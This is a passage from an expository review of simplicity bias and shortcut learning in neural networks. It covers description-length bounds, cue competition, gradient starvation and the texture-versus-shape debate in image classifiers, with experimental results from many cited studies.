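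Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are also short under the chosen weights, which is an assumption about the problem. The formulas support this reply. The second differs from the first only in that it has K(h) ln 2 in place of ln N, and it holds because only about 2ᴷ functions have descriptions of K bits. Short functions get a better guarantee because there are few of them, as in the classical argument. A language with a short word for "grue" would give an equally valid bound. Wilson accepts that any starting weights give a valid bound and that a poor choice only makes it loose.

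Wilson is right, however, that the bound gives meaningful numbers for real networks, and that it separates networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones, which the classical bounds fail to do. It does not explain why short functions fit real data. It also cannot separate a colour rule from a shape rule, because both are short and fit every example.

Wilson also recommends building learners on this principle, with a very flexible class of functions and a mild preference for the simple ones. The main example fits a curve to points using powers of x up to the 15th. To the usual error, the learner adds a penalty

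Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the weight on the j-th power of x, so higher powers cost more. If the points lie on a straight line, the learner returns a straight line. If they do not, it uses as many powers as it needs. In Wilson's tests, this learner did at least as well as a plain second-order or plain 15th-order curve for every problem and every amount of data.

But the penalty also depends on describing functions in powers of x. An exact formula for a sine wave needs infinitely many of these powers, but the same wave would be one of the simplest functions for a learner that built its curves from waves.

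### Why short rules fit real data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data and neural networks both tend towards low complexity. They showed that trained networks can compress the labels of many datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which makes no sense for a table. The networks still performed well, and a bound of the kind Wilson describes came close to their actual error on most of the tables.

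The researchers also tested language models on number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas that used addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their shortest formula got longer, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even GPT-2 models with random weights tended to repeat a short pattern when generating strings from two symbols, and training strengthened this tendency.

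This is good evidence that one bias can suit many kinds of data, but weaker evidence that the bias is towards simplicity in general, because the researchers chose languages in which people would also find the short descriptions natural. Training on human text may have taught GPT-3 to favour human arithmetic, but that cannot explain the behaviour of untrained models. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers cannot carry out many short algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation per input, and explicitly set aside inputs from outside the training distribution.

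Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to explain why a preference for simple functions works, without endorsing any of them. One is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen, for instance, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a sweeping assumption hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but that this success is what needs explaining.

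Another possible explanation is that the data are simple, partly because of how people collect, sort and label them. This process can leave simple patterns that nobody put there deliberately, and a machine can find them by trying very many patterns. This explanation works better for curated datasets than for text copied wholesale from the internet. It also offers some hope for alignment, since people who select and label data are likely to leave traces of the distinctions they care about. But human practice also leaves other simple patterns, such as the chest drains in the X-rays of collapsed lungs.

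The last option is to give up on a general principle and ask which bias suits which field. Some philosophers have argued that networks do well on photographs because they are good at exploiting particular statistical regularities in them, such as correlations among many pixels at once. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite later work by Teney and others finding that ordinary ReLU networks are nearly optimal for classifying images but not for learning from tables. This does not contradict the results of Goldblum and colleagues, because a network can do well on tables without being the best choice for them.

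The local approach has the most support, but its claims are also the most limited. Even if a bias predicts labels well in one field, that is no reason to expect it to make networks generalize as people intend there, let alone in another field.

### What people find simple

People's measure of simplicity can also be tested by experiment. In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported that people find a Boolean concept, a rule that sorts things by yes-or-no features, harder to learn the longer its shortest logical formula is. His formulas use "and", "or" and "not", and the finding depends on that choice because other logical words could change the lengths. With these three words, a rule about one feature needs only one mention of a feature, while parity of three features needs ten. Adding a sign for "one or the other but not both" would reduce the ten to three.

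*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* examines a different kind of simplicity. In the main experiment, 202 people saw ten dots and two shapes and judged which shape the dots had come from. One shape might be a single point and the other a line. If the dots lie equally far from both, the point is the better guess, because the line could have produced dots anywhere along its length and so gives less probability to dots in this place. An ideal reasoner therefore penalises flexible explanations by a definite amount, and the researchers could compare people with that ideal.

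The researchers measured people's sensitivity to four kinds of flexibility on a scale where 0 means that a person considers only distance and 1 matches the ideal. People could hardly have learned the penalties during the experiment, because they received feedback only after every 100 trials, and applying the penalties correctly would have gained them only about five more right answers in the whole session. In a second experiment, the researchers told 201 other people to pick the shape closer to the centre of the dots, so applying any penalty was a mistake.

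| Source of flexibility | Which shape produced the dots? | Which shape is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Best-fitting point lies at an end of the line | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Length of the line | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Curvature of the line near the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People penalised flexibility in both experiments, even the one where doing so made their answers worse. They also weighted the four kinds of flexibility unevenly, overreacting to the difference between a point and a line and nearly ignoring a line's length. The researchers suggest that people may give more weight to features that are easier to assess.

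The same researchers trained 50 networks on each version of the task. Networks trained to say which shape had produced the dots came close to the ideal on all four measures. Those trained to pick the closer shape had sensitivities near zero. So people already had the preference and kept it when the task changed, while the networks acquired it only when the training labels rewarded it.

This does not show that networks lack the kind of simplicity bias discussed earlier. The penalty here applies to the flexibility of an explanation, much as classical learning theory penalises large classes, not to the complexity of the function the network computes. One of the paper's reviewers also pointed out that the experiments used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that two of the four penalties also depend on where the dots fall, so those two took many values over the trials, but agreed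 that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing.

### People and networks on the same tasks

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, compared people and networks more directly. They had 87 people learn to tell good bees from bad ones. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two options for each, making eight possible bees. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", did better than chance but got some bees wrong. Participants saw all eight bees 48 times and learned after each choice whether it was right. The researchers also trained small networks with 20 hidden units on the same rules and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

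Both groups learned the bees that fitted the one-feature rules faster than the exceptions. The researchers also estimated which rule each person was using at each point and calculated that rule's sensitivity to changes in a single feature, the measure on which parity scores highest. Sensitivity rose during learning in both people and networks, so both began with simple rules and moved to more complex ones.

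The early rules also seemed to affect what people did later. In a final test, the researchers hid one feature of each bee and gave no feedback. People who had relied more on a given feature during learning also relied on it more in the test, even though they had mastered the full rule by then. This result comes from only 20 participants, and the researchers do not report a matching test for the networks.

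This is the clearest agreement between people and networks, but the design made agreement easier. The networks received each bee as three digits, one per feature, so the researchers had already chosen which features described it. Given a photograph instead, a network would have to find wings and legs among the pixels and might use something else, such as the background.

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues tested people with photographs. In one task, 91 people sorted 120 pictures of objects into gifts for two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. In the other, 82 people made 60 choices between two pictures, trying to collect as much reward as possible. The right answers depended on one property of the object, either how metallic, food-related or animal-related it was. No picture appeared twice,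 so participants had to generalise every time, and they learned to do so within a few trials.

The researchers then took 86 pretrained networks and recorded their internal response to each picture, or to its name for language models. They fitted a linear model to these responses, using only the pictures a participant had already seen, and checked how well it predicted the participant's next choice. Nearly all the networks predicted choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, took the top seven places in the sorting task and the top six in the reward task. In the sorting task, 16 of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than the features the researchers had used to set the right answers, and 14 of those 16 were CLIP models.

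Networks trained on more images predicted people better (a correlation of 0.52), and so did networks with more weights (0.48). CLIP's advantage did not come entirely from its training data. But networks that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgements showed no consistent improvement. The right training can bring a network's measure of similarity closer to people's, but training it directly to match human judgements does not reliably do so.

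In this experiment, the linear model received correct answers based on a single property drawn from people's judgements of similarity. The results show that many networks represent the property people had in mind well enough for a linear model to learn it from a few examples. They do not show which property a network would use if several fitted the examples equally well. People often go by an object's shape in such cases, but a network may encode shape and still rely on something else.

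## How a network chooses between cues that both work

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise them by either the animal or the grass. When a network learns a rule like the grass one, Geirhos and colleagues call it shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training examples and on new examples of the same kind, but fails after a distribution shift where the intended rule would still work. A shortcut feature, such as the grass, predicts the label in the training data but is not the feature people meant the network to use.

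A shortcut passes the ordinary test that would expose an overfitted rule. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people intended. In the pictures of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used, the moons were smaller, so counting white pixels would have worked as well as using location or shape. If someone had wanted to sort the objects by size, counting white pixels would have been close to the intended rule.

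Shortcuts also turn up outside image recognition. BERT, an early language model, did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument in one dataset just by detecting the word "not". A hiring tool at Amazon learned from past decisions to prefer men, and removing applicants' names did not help, because it could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by the smell of its paint, though they had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly.

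### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and at Indiana University's hospital network. The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH and scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a random image with pneumonia above a random image without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

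The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined set was easier because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Most comparisons between an image with pneumonia and one without were therefore between hospitals, and a rule based only on an image's hospital scored 0.861.

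Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both training hospitals. One clue it used was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify it. The researchers found the token by examining the network that identified hospitals, so this does not prove that the pneumonia network used it.

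A further experiment gives better evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue. The researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
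|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital helped predict the disease, the networks did better on the ordinary test but not on the Indiana data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, the gap between the two tests was statistically significant in all four unequal groups and almost disappeared in the equal one.

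### Digits and vehicles

In hospital data, researchers can't set exactly how reliable each cue is or how hard it is to learn. For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that studied goal misgeneralization, built datasets that let them control both. In the best known of these, each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class pairs a 0 with a car, and every image in the other pairs a 1 with a truck. The training set had 50,000 images.

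The researchers trained four standard image-recognition architectures, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. To find out whether the networks relied on the digit half of each image or the vehicle half, they replaced one half at a time with a random choice from either class. Accuracy fell to chance when the digits were random, but it didn't change when the vehicles were, and the networks' confidence stayed practically the same. A safeguard that detects unusual inputs by monitoring a network's confidence would therefore miss a mismatched pair, such as a 0 with a truck.

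One of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. That is still less than 100%, so one could argue that the networks just preferred the more reliable cue.

Experiments with artificial data rule out this explanation. Each input was a list of numbers, usually 50. One number was a simple cue, for which a single cut-off separated the two classes. The others were complex cues, in which the classes alternated across five or seven bands, so a rule had to switch its answer several times as the number increased. All the cues were perfectly reliable, yet the networks used only the simple one, even when it came with 249 complex ones. When the researchers removed the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the complex cues.

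Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue unreliable, so that it could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while the seven-band cues remained perfect. The networks still relied on the simple cue alone and got about 95% of new examples right. They got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right, so they had fitted most of the exceptions to the simple rule without learning any of the cues that would have explained them. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not change this.

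This result is more troubling than ordinary shortcut learning because the networks lost accuracy even on data of the same kind they were trained on. But it comes from small networks and artificial data, and real cues are rarely so neatly separated. Shah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent ends up relying almost entirely on the simple cue when the network has one hidden layer and the complex cue has three bands, even if the gap between the classes is much narrower on the simple cue. Averaging the answers of several trained networks did not help much, since every network used the same cue.

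### Which cue comes first

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues tested which cue networks rely on when several are equally reliable. Their images were simple drawings of triangles, squares and ellipses that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, these four properties always changed together, as when every square is red and every circle is blue, so each predicted the label perfectly. The test set contained every combination. For each property, the researchers calculated how often a network's answers matched the label given by that property alone. With three labels, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other properties.

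All three architectures tested relied on colour far more than on any other cue: a plain network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The plain network and the transformer performed at chance level on the other cues. The convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Results varied little across ten random starting points. When the researchers left colour out of the set of cues, size became the dominant cue.

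A repeat of the experiment used photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks tended to favour ethnicity, then gender, then age. This preference was weaker than the one for colour in the drawings, and no mixture of the three cues fully explained the networks' answers, so they were probably using something else as well. The order matters for fairness because a network may rely on ethnicity even when other cues would predict the label equally well.

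Scimeca and colleagues report that the cues networks prefer have lower estimated Kolmogorov complexity, meaning a shorter description, and that far more weight settings produce rules based on them. They use these two differences to explain the order of preference. Their findings fit what Valle Pérez and colleagues found in small random networks. The networks could learn the neglected cues when Scimeca's team trained them on all combinations of cues and labelled each combination by the neglected cue.

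But a cue's place in the order can depend on its size in the picture. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data from two hidden numbers, a "core" cue that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a "shortcut" cue that did so no more often. To make a cue more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input by a constant. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, which would use both cues to some extent.

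When the cues were equally reliable, networks relied more on the more available one. When that cue was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less reliable. In one set of tests, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input as the core cue, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, had almost no such bias, but a single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh units was enough to create one.

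Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for this trade-off in very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is the amplification of a cue and μ is its predictivity, expressed as the distance of each class's average from the dividing line in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this formula, the less reliable cue comes out ahead if it is more than about 24% stronger. The derivation relies on several approximations, and it gives only the direction of the bias. How large the bias would be at such a small difference in strength is another matter.

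The same pattern appeared in pictures. In images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the label, a convolutional network favoured the circle when it was larger than the square, even if the circle's colour was less reliable. The researchers also used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, where the bird indicated the right label 99% of the time. As they made the background more reliable, the network's accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting fell much more than an ideal classifier's would have. Accuracy on these birds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour.

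These results make it harder to argue that networks prefer the cue with the shortest description. The instruction "go by the colour of the circle" is no shorter when the circle is large. A background is not obviously simpler than a bird, but it covers more of the picture.

### How one cue starves another

The strongest cue seems to crowd out the rest because of how networks learn from their errors. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They described it as frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones.

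Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. For a yes-or-no question, let m be the network's score in favour of the right answer, so that m is positive when the network is right and larger when it is more confident. The loss on one example, and the strength with which that example pulls on the weights, are

loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

pull = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

An example the network is unsure about (m = 0) has a pull of 0.5. The pull drops to 0.12 at m = 2 and to 0.007 at m = 5. Once the network confidently gets an example right, that example has almost no further influence, whichever cue produced the answer.

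Suppose two cues both indicate the right answer in every training example, but cue A is three times as strong in the input as cue B. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, A's contribution to the score grows nine times as fast as B's. The stronger input makes A's weight grow three times as fast, and that weight is then multiplied by an input three times as strong. When the total score reaches 5, A contributes 4.5 and B only 0.5. Learning has nearly stopped by then, so B's contribution stays small. If B had been the only cue, its contribution would have grown to 5.

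Suppose that in a new input, A points the wrong way and B the right way. The score is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so the model gives the right answer a probability of less than 2%, even though both cues were equally reliable in training.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The researchers proved that this happens in very wide networks with two classes and two features of unequal strength, provided that the features' learning is slightly coupled. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane from two curved, interlocking classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap that a straight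 line could pass through, the network used the horizontal direction and ignored the vertical one. Training for longer, adding weight decay or changing the architecture did not bring the curved boundary back.

To fix this, they replace weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, which discourages extreme confidence. The penalty cancels the terms that link the features in their equations, and in the experiment the network learned the curved boundary again. It encourages a network to use more of the available cues, but it provides no information about which cues people intended.

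Starvation is not always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that if the strongest feature is also reliable on new data, ignoring weaker ones can prevent overfitting. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that starvation may be part of why networks generalize so well. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally good signal also predicts food.

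The example with cues A and B used a linear model, but Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had almost no bias towards the stronger cue. This is because their cues, unlike A and B, were sometimes wrong. Training examples on which the stronger cue fails keep affecting the weights, so a linear model trained for long enough will settle on the best weighting of the two cues, however strong each one is in the input. A nonlinear network can deal with these failures in other ways. Shah and colleagues' networks fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning the better cue, so occasional errors in a shortcut may not stop a network from relying on it.

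### Counting bits

How many errors would be enough? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an answer based on data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of pictures that they already have, using as few bits as possible. One way is to send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its mistakes. The total length of the message is

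total bits = bits for the rule + N × average bits per label

where N is the number of examples. Marty and colleagues hypothesise that a network trained on N examples will behave like the rule with the smallest total.

Labels take fewer bits to encode, on average, with a more reliable rule. If a rule is right 90% of the time and assigns its answers that probability, a label takes log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits when the rule is right and log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.469 bits. For a rule that is right 99% of the time, the average is 0.081 bits.

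Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and is right 99% of the time. The intended rule takes 480 more bits to describe but saves about 0.388 bits on every example, so its total is lower after 480 / 0.388, or about 1,240 examples. The last column of the table shows a shortcut that also takes 20 bits but never fails in training.

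| Training examples | Intended rule | Shortcut, right 90% of the time | Shortcut that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 508 bits | 67 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 581 bits | 489 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,240 | 600 bits | 602 bits | 20 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,308 bits | 4,710 bits | 20 bits |

If the shortcut never fails in training, more data never helps. This is true of the red squares and blue circles, and of the digits in Shah and colleagues' joined images. If the shortcut fails very rarely, more data helps, but slowly. A shortcut that fails once in 1,000 examples uses only 0.0114 more bits per label than an intended rule that is always right, so the intended rule needs about 42,000 examples to make up its 480 extra bits.

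More data can also favour the wrong rule. Suppose a third rule depends on quirks of the training set, takes 5,000 bits to describe and is right 99.9% of the time. After about 65,000 examples, it gives a shorter total description of the data than the intended rule does. The intended rule therefore gives the shortest total description only between about 1,240 and 65,000 examples. In that range, a preference for simplicity favours it over the more complicated third rule, but with fewer examples the same preference favours the shortcut.

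Marty and colleagues tested both kinds of switch with networks that classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Each digit had a colour that was an easy but less reliable cue, and some pixels at the edge of the image formed a watermark. The watermark could improve predictions only if the network learned many arbitrary patterns. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. When the watermarks were informative, networks given still more data moved away from shape.

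The researchers then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermark patterns. The training set size at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. Networks abandoned less reliable shortcuts with less training data, and needed more data to move away from shape when there were more watermark patterns. However, they switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

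The researchers estimated the bits for the rule by training the same kind of network on data in which only one cue was informative, then adding up the extra prediction errors it made before it mastered that cue. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The measure differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate, and it avoids an arbitrary choice of language because it is based on the network itself. But predicting which cue a network will rely on then requires knowing what the cues are and first training networks on each one separately.

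Description length may explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment stayed with a simple cue that was right only 95% of the time, even though they had enough data to learn complex cues that were perfect. They may not have had enough data to make switching worthwhile. Suppose a network has to guess on about n examples before it masters a complex cue. By Marty and colleagues' measure, that cue takes about n bits to encode. The simple cue was uninformative for 10% of the examples and perfect for the rest, so using it took only about 0.1 bits per label. Switching would therefore shorten the total description only after about 10n examples. On this reading, a much larger training set should have produced a switch. Gradient descent might still have remained stuck, though, since nothing guarantees that it finds the rule with the shortest total description.

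### Changing the preference

Networks trained by gradient descent need not all favour the same cues. Scimeca and colleagues found the same favourites in three quite different architectures, but Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, showed that changing a single component can shift the preference. They replaced the usual ReLU activation function with one optimised for a particular task. To optimise it, they trained a network with a given function, checked how well it did on separate validation images, adjusted the function's shape and started again with fresh weights.

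They applied this to collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, this time with ten classes. In each training image, both the digit and the photograph indicated the label. A plain ReLU network relied on the digits. When only the photographs were informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers then optimised one activation function for using the digits and another for using the photographs. Each function made networks rely more on the part it was optimised for, although the training images and training method were the same.

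The preference for digits depends on how well each cue suits the architecture, so it is not a fixed property of gradient descent. Different architectures may favour the same cue partly because they share components such as ReLU or similar activation functions.

The shift was only partial. Even with the activation function optimised for photographs, the network was less accurate on them than one trained on images in which only the photographs were informative. Teney and colleagues also found that if they trained the network for long enough, it went back to relying mainly on the simpler features. The researchers also had to specify which cue they wanted. To optimise for photographs, they needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and the training set contained no such images.

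## Texture and shape in image recognition

Researchers designed the joined images of digits and vehicles to give networks a choice of features, but ordinary photographs offer similar choices. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, and a network could learn to recognise cats by either. Until about 2018, many researchers assumed that networks relied on shape. On this view, early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise whole objects. This did not fit some findings that networks could still recognise pictures after researchers had scrambled their layout, and that they did badly on sketches, which have shapes but no textures.

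### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) compared people and networks on the same pictures. The networks did much worse than people on the first set, black silhouettes and line drawings, but perhaps only because they had not been trained on such pictures. The researchers therefore needed images that looked more like photographs but whose shape and texture indicated different answers.

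They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cats, bottles and trucks. They also collected 48 textures, three per category. Animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur, and bottle textures were pictures crowded with bottles. They combined the two sets using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category produced five images, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category. The other 1,200 were cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

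Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise that limited further processing. They had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right answer and gave instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers also gave the images to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and translated the networks' answers into the 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified all the original objects and textures.

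The researchers summarised the answers with a measure called shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of cue-conflict images that a person or network classified by shape, and N_texture is the number classified by texture. Neither number includes images that they put in a third category.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
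| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, labelled the cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant. Its next two guesses were a kind of lemur and a black swan. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and pick the texture. With a second type of image, made by filling an object's silhouette with a texture, people still went by shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly.

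To test whether the networks could use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer indicated the class, but the object's overall shape mostly survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It also coped better with most kinds of distortion, such as added noise or low contrast, despite not having trained on distorted pictures. It correctly classified only 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then on the ordinary set alone removed this disadvantage.

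The experiment is eight years old, and the four networks it tested are older. It became the standard test of what image networks rely on. Researchers have since disputed why the networks relied on texture and whether the test measures this reliance properly.

### Why the networks used texture

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that texture might be a shortcut and compared the networks' behaviour to Occam's razor: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN [convolutional neural network] learn much else?" On ImageNet, textures are nearly sufficient. One ResNet-50 was modified to use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so it cannot take into account how distant parts of an object fit together. Its top five guesses still included the right class for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted version.

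A cue can be enough to classify images without being easier to learn than another cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested how easy shape and texture were to learn by training some networks to name the shape and others to name the texture in images where the two conflicted. The fairest comparison used large letters made of many copies of a different small letter, so that the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. The researchers concluded that the preference for texture seemed to come from training on ImageNet and not from the networks' inductive biases.

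Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping, one step in that training, contributed to the networks' preference for texture. Developers usually show a network a random crop of each photograph, enlarged to a standard size. The crop can be as small as 8% of the picture, so a crop of a cat may contain only fur. This makes shape a less reliable cue while leaving texture mostly intact. The researchers retrained four networks on crops from the centre of each picture instead. Shape bias rose in all of them, but only from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, and all four still favoured texture.

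Other changes to the training images had a larger combined effect. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 as the researchers added these changes one at a time.

| Training pictures | Shape bias | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
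| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + all changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Changing the architecture made less difference. Three networks that other researchers had modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. Replacing convolution with attention, the main operation in transformers, hardly changed the score. The networks that favoured texture still detected shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of a standard ResNet-50. These classifiers identified the shape in 66% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 81%, compared with about 6% for guessing. In AlexNet, shape was easier to identify than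 texture. Both networks lost some of the shape information in their final layers.

The same dispute came up among alignment researchers. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* explains networks' choice of colour over shape by which rule is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. The commenter TurnTrout replied that the data mattered more. TurnTrout attributed the preference for texture to small random crops, cited the networks modelled on primates as further evidence, and said that networks reliably learn to use shape when the crops are more natural. Evan Hubinger, who gave the talk, answered that it makes no sense to ask whether data or inductive bias matters more, because with only one of them fixed, a network could learn essentially anything.

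TurnTrout's explanation is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size. With centre crops alone, ResNet-50 still classified by texture more than twice as often as by shape, and reversing that preference took several more changes. Hubinger is right that neither the training pictures nor the architecture determines the result alone. But when Hermann and colleagues varied each while keeping the other fixed, the training pictures made a much larger difference.

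### Problems with the test

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without a network getting better at recognising shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time. They also tested networks whose weights had been rounded more and more coarsely, a common way to save memory. The networks became less accurate on ordinary pictures, but their shape bias rose.

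The score also depends on which answers the network is allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all their usual classes, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the same networks chose from a restricted list of classes for the same images, the averages were 20% and 30%. These averages correspond to shape biases of about 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted list.

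The images themselves may favour texture. Style transfer paints the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test with the texture removed from the background. This change raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did, which suggests that the score reflects more than how networks represent shape.

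Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in individual images. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For the original cue-conflict images, people scored 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures. Many of the images apparently contained no texture that people could reliably name, so people may have chosen the shape because it was the only thing they recognised.

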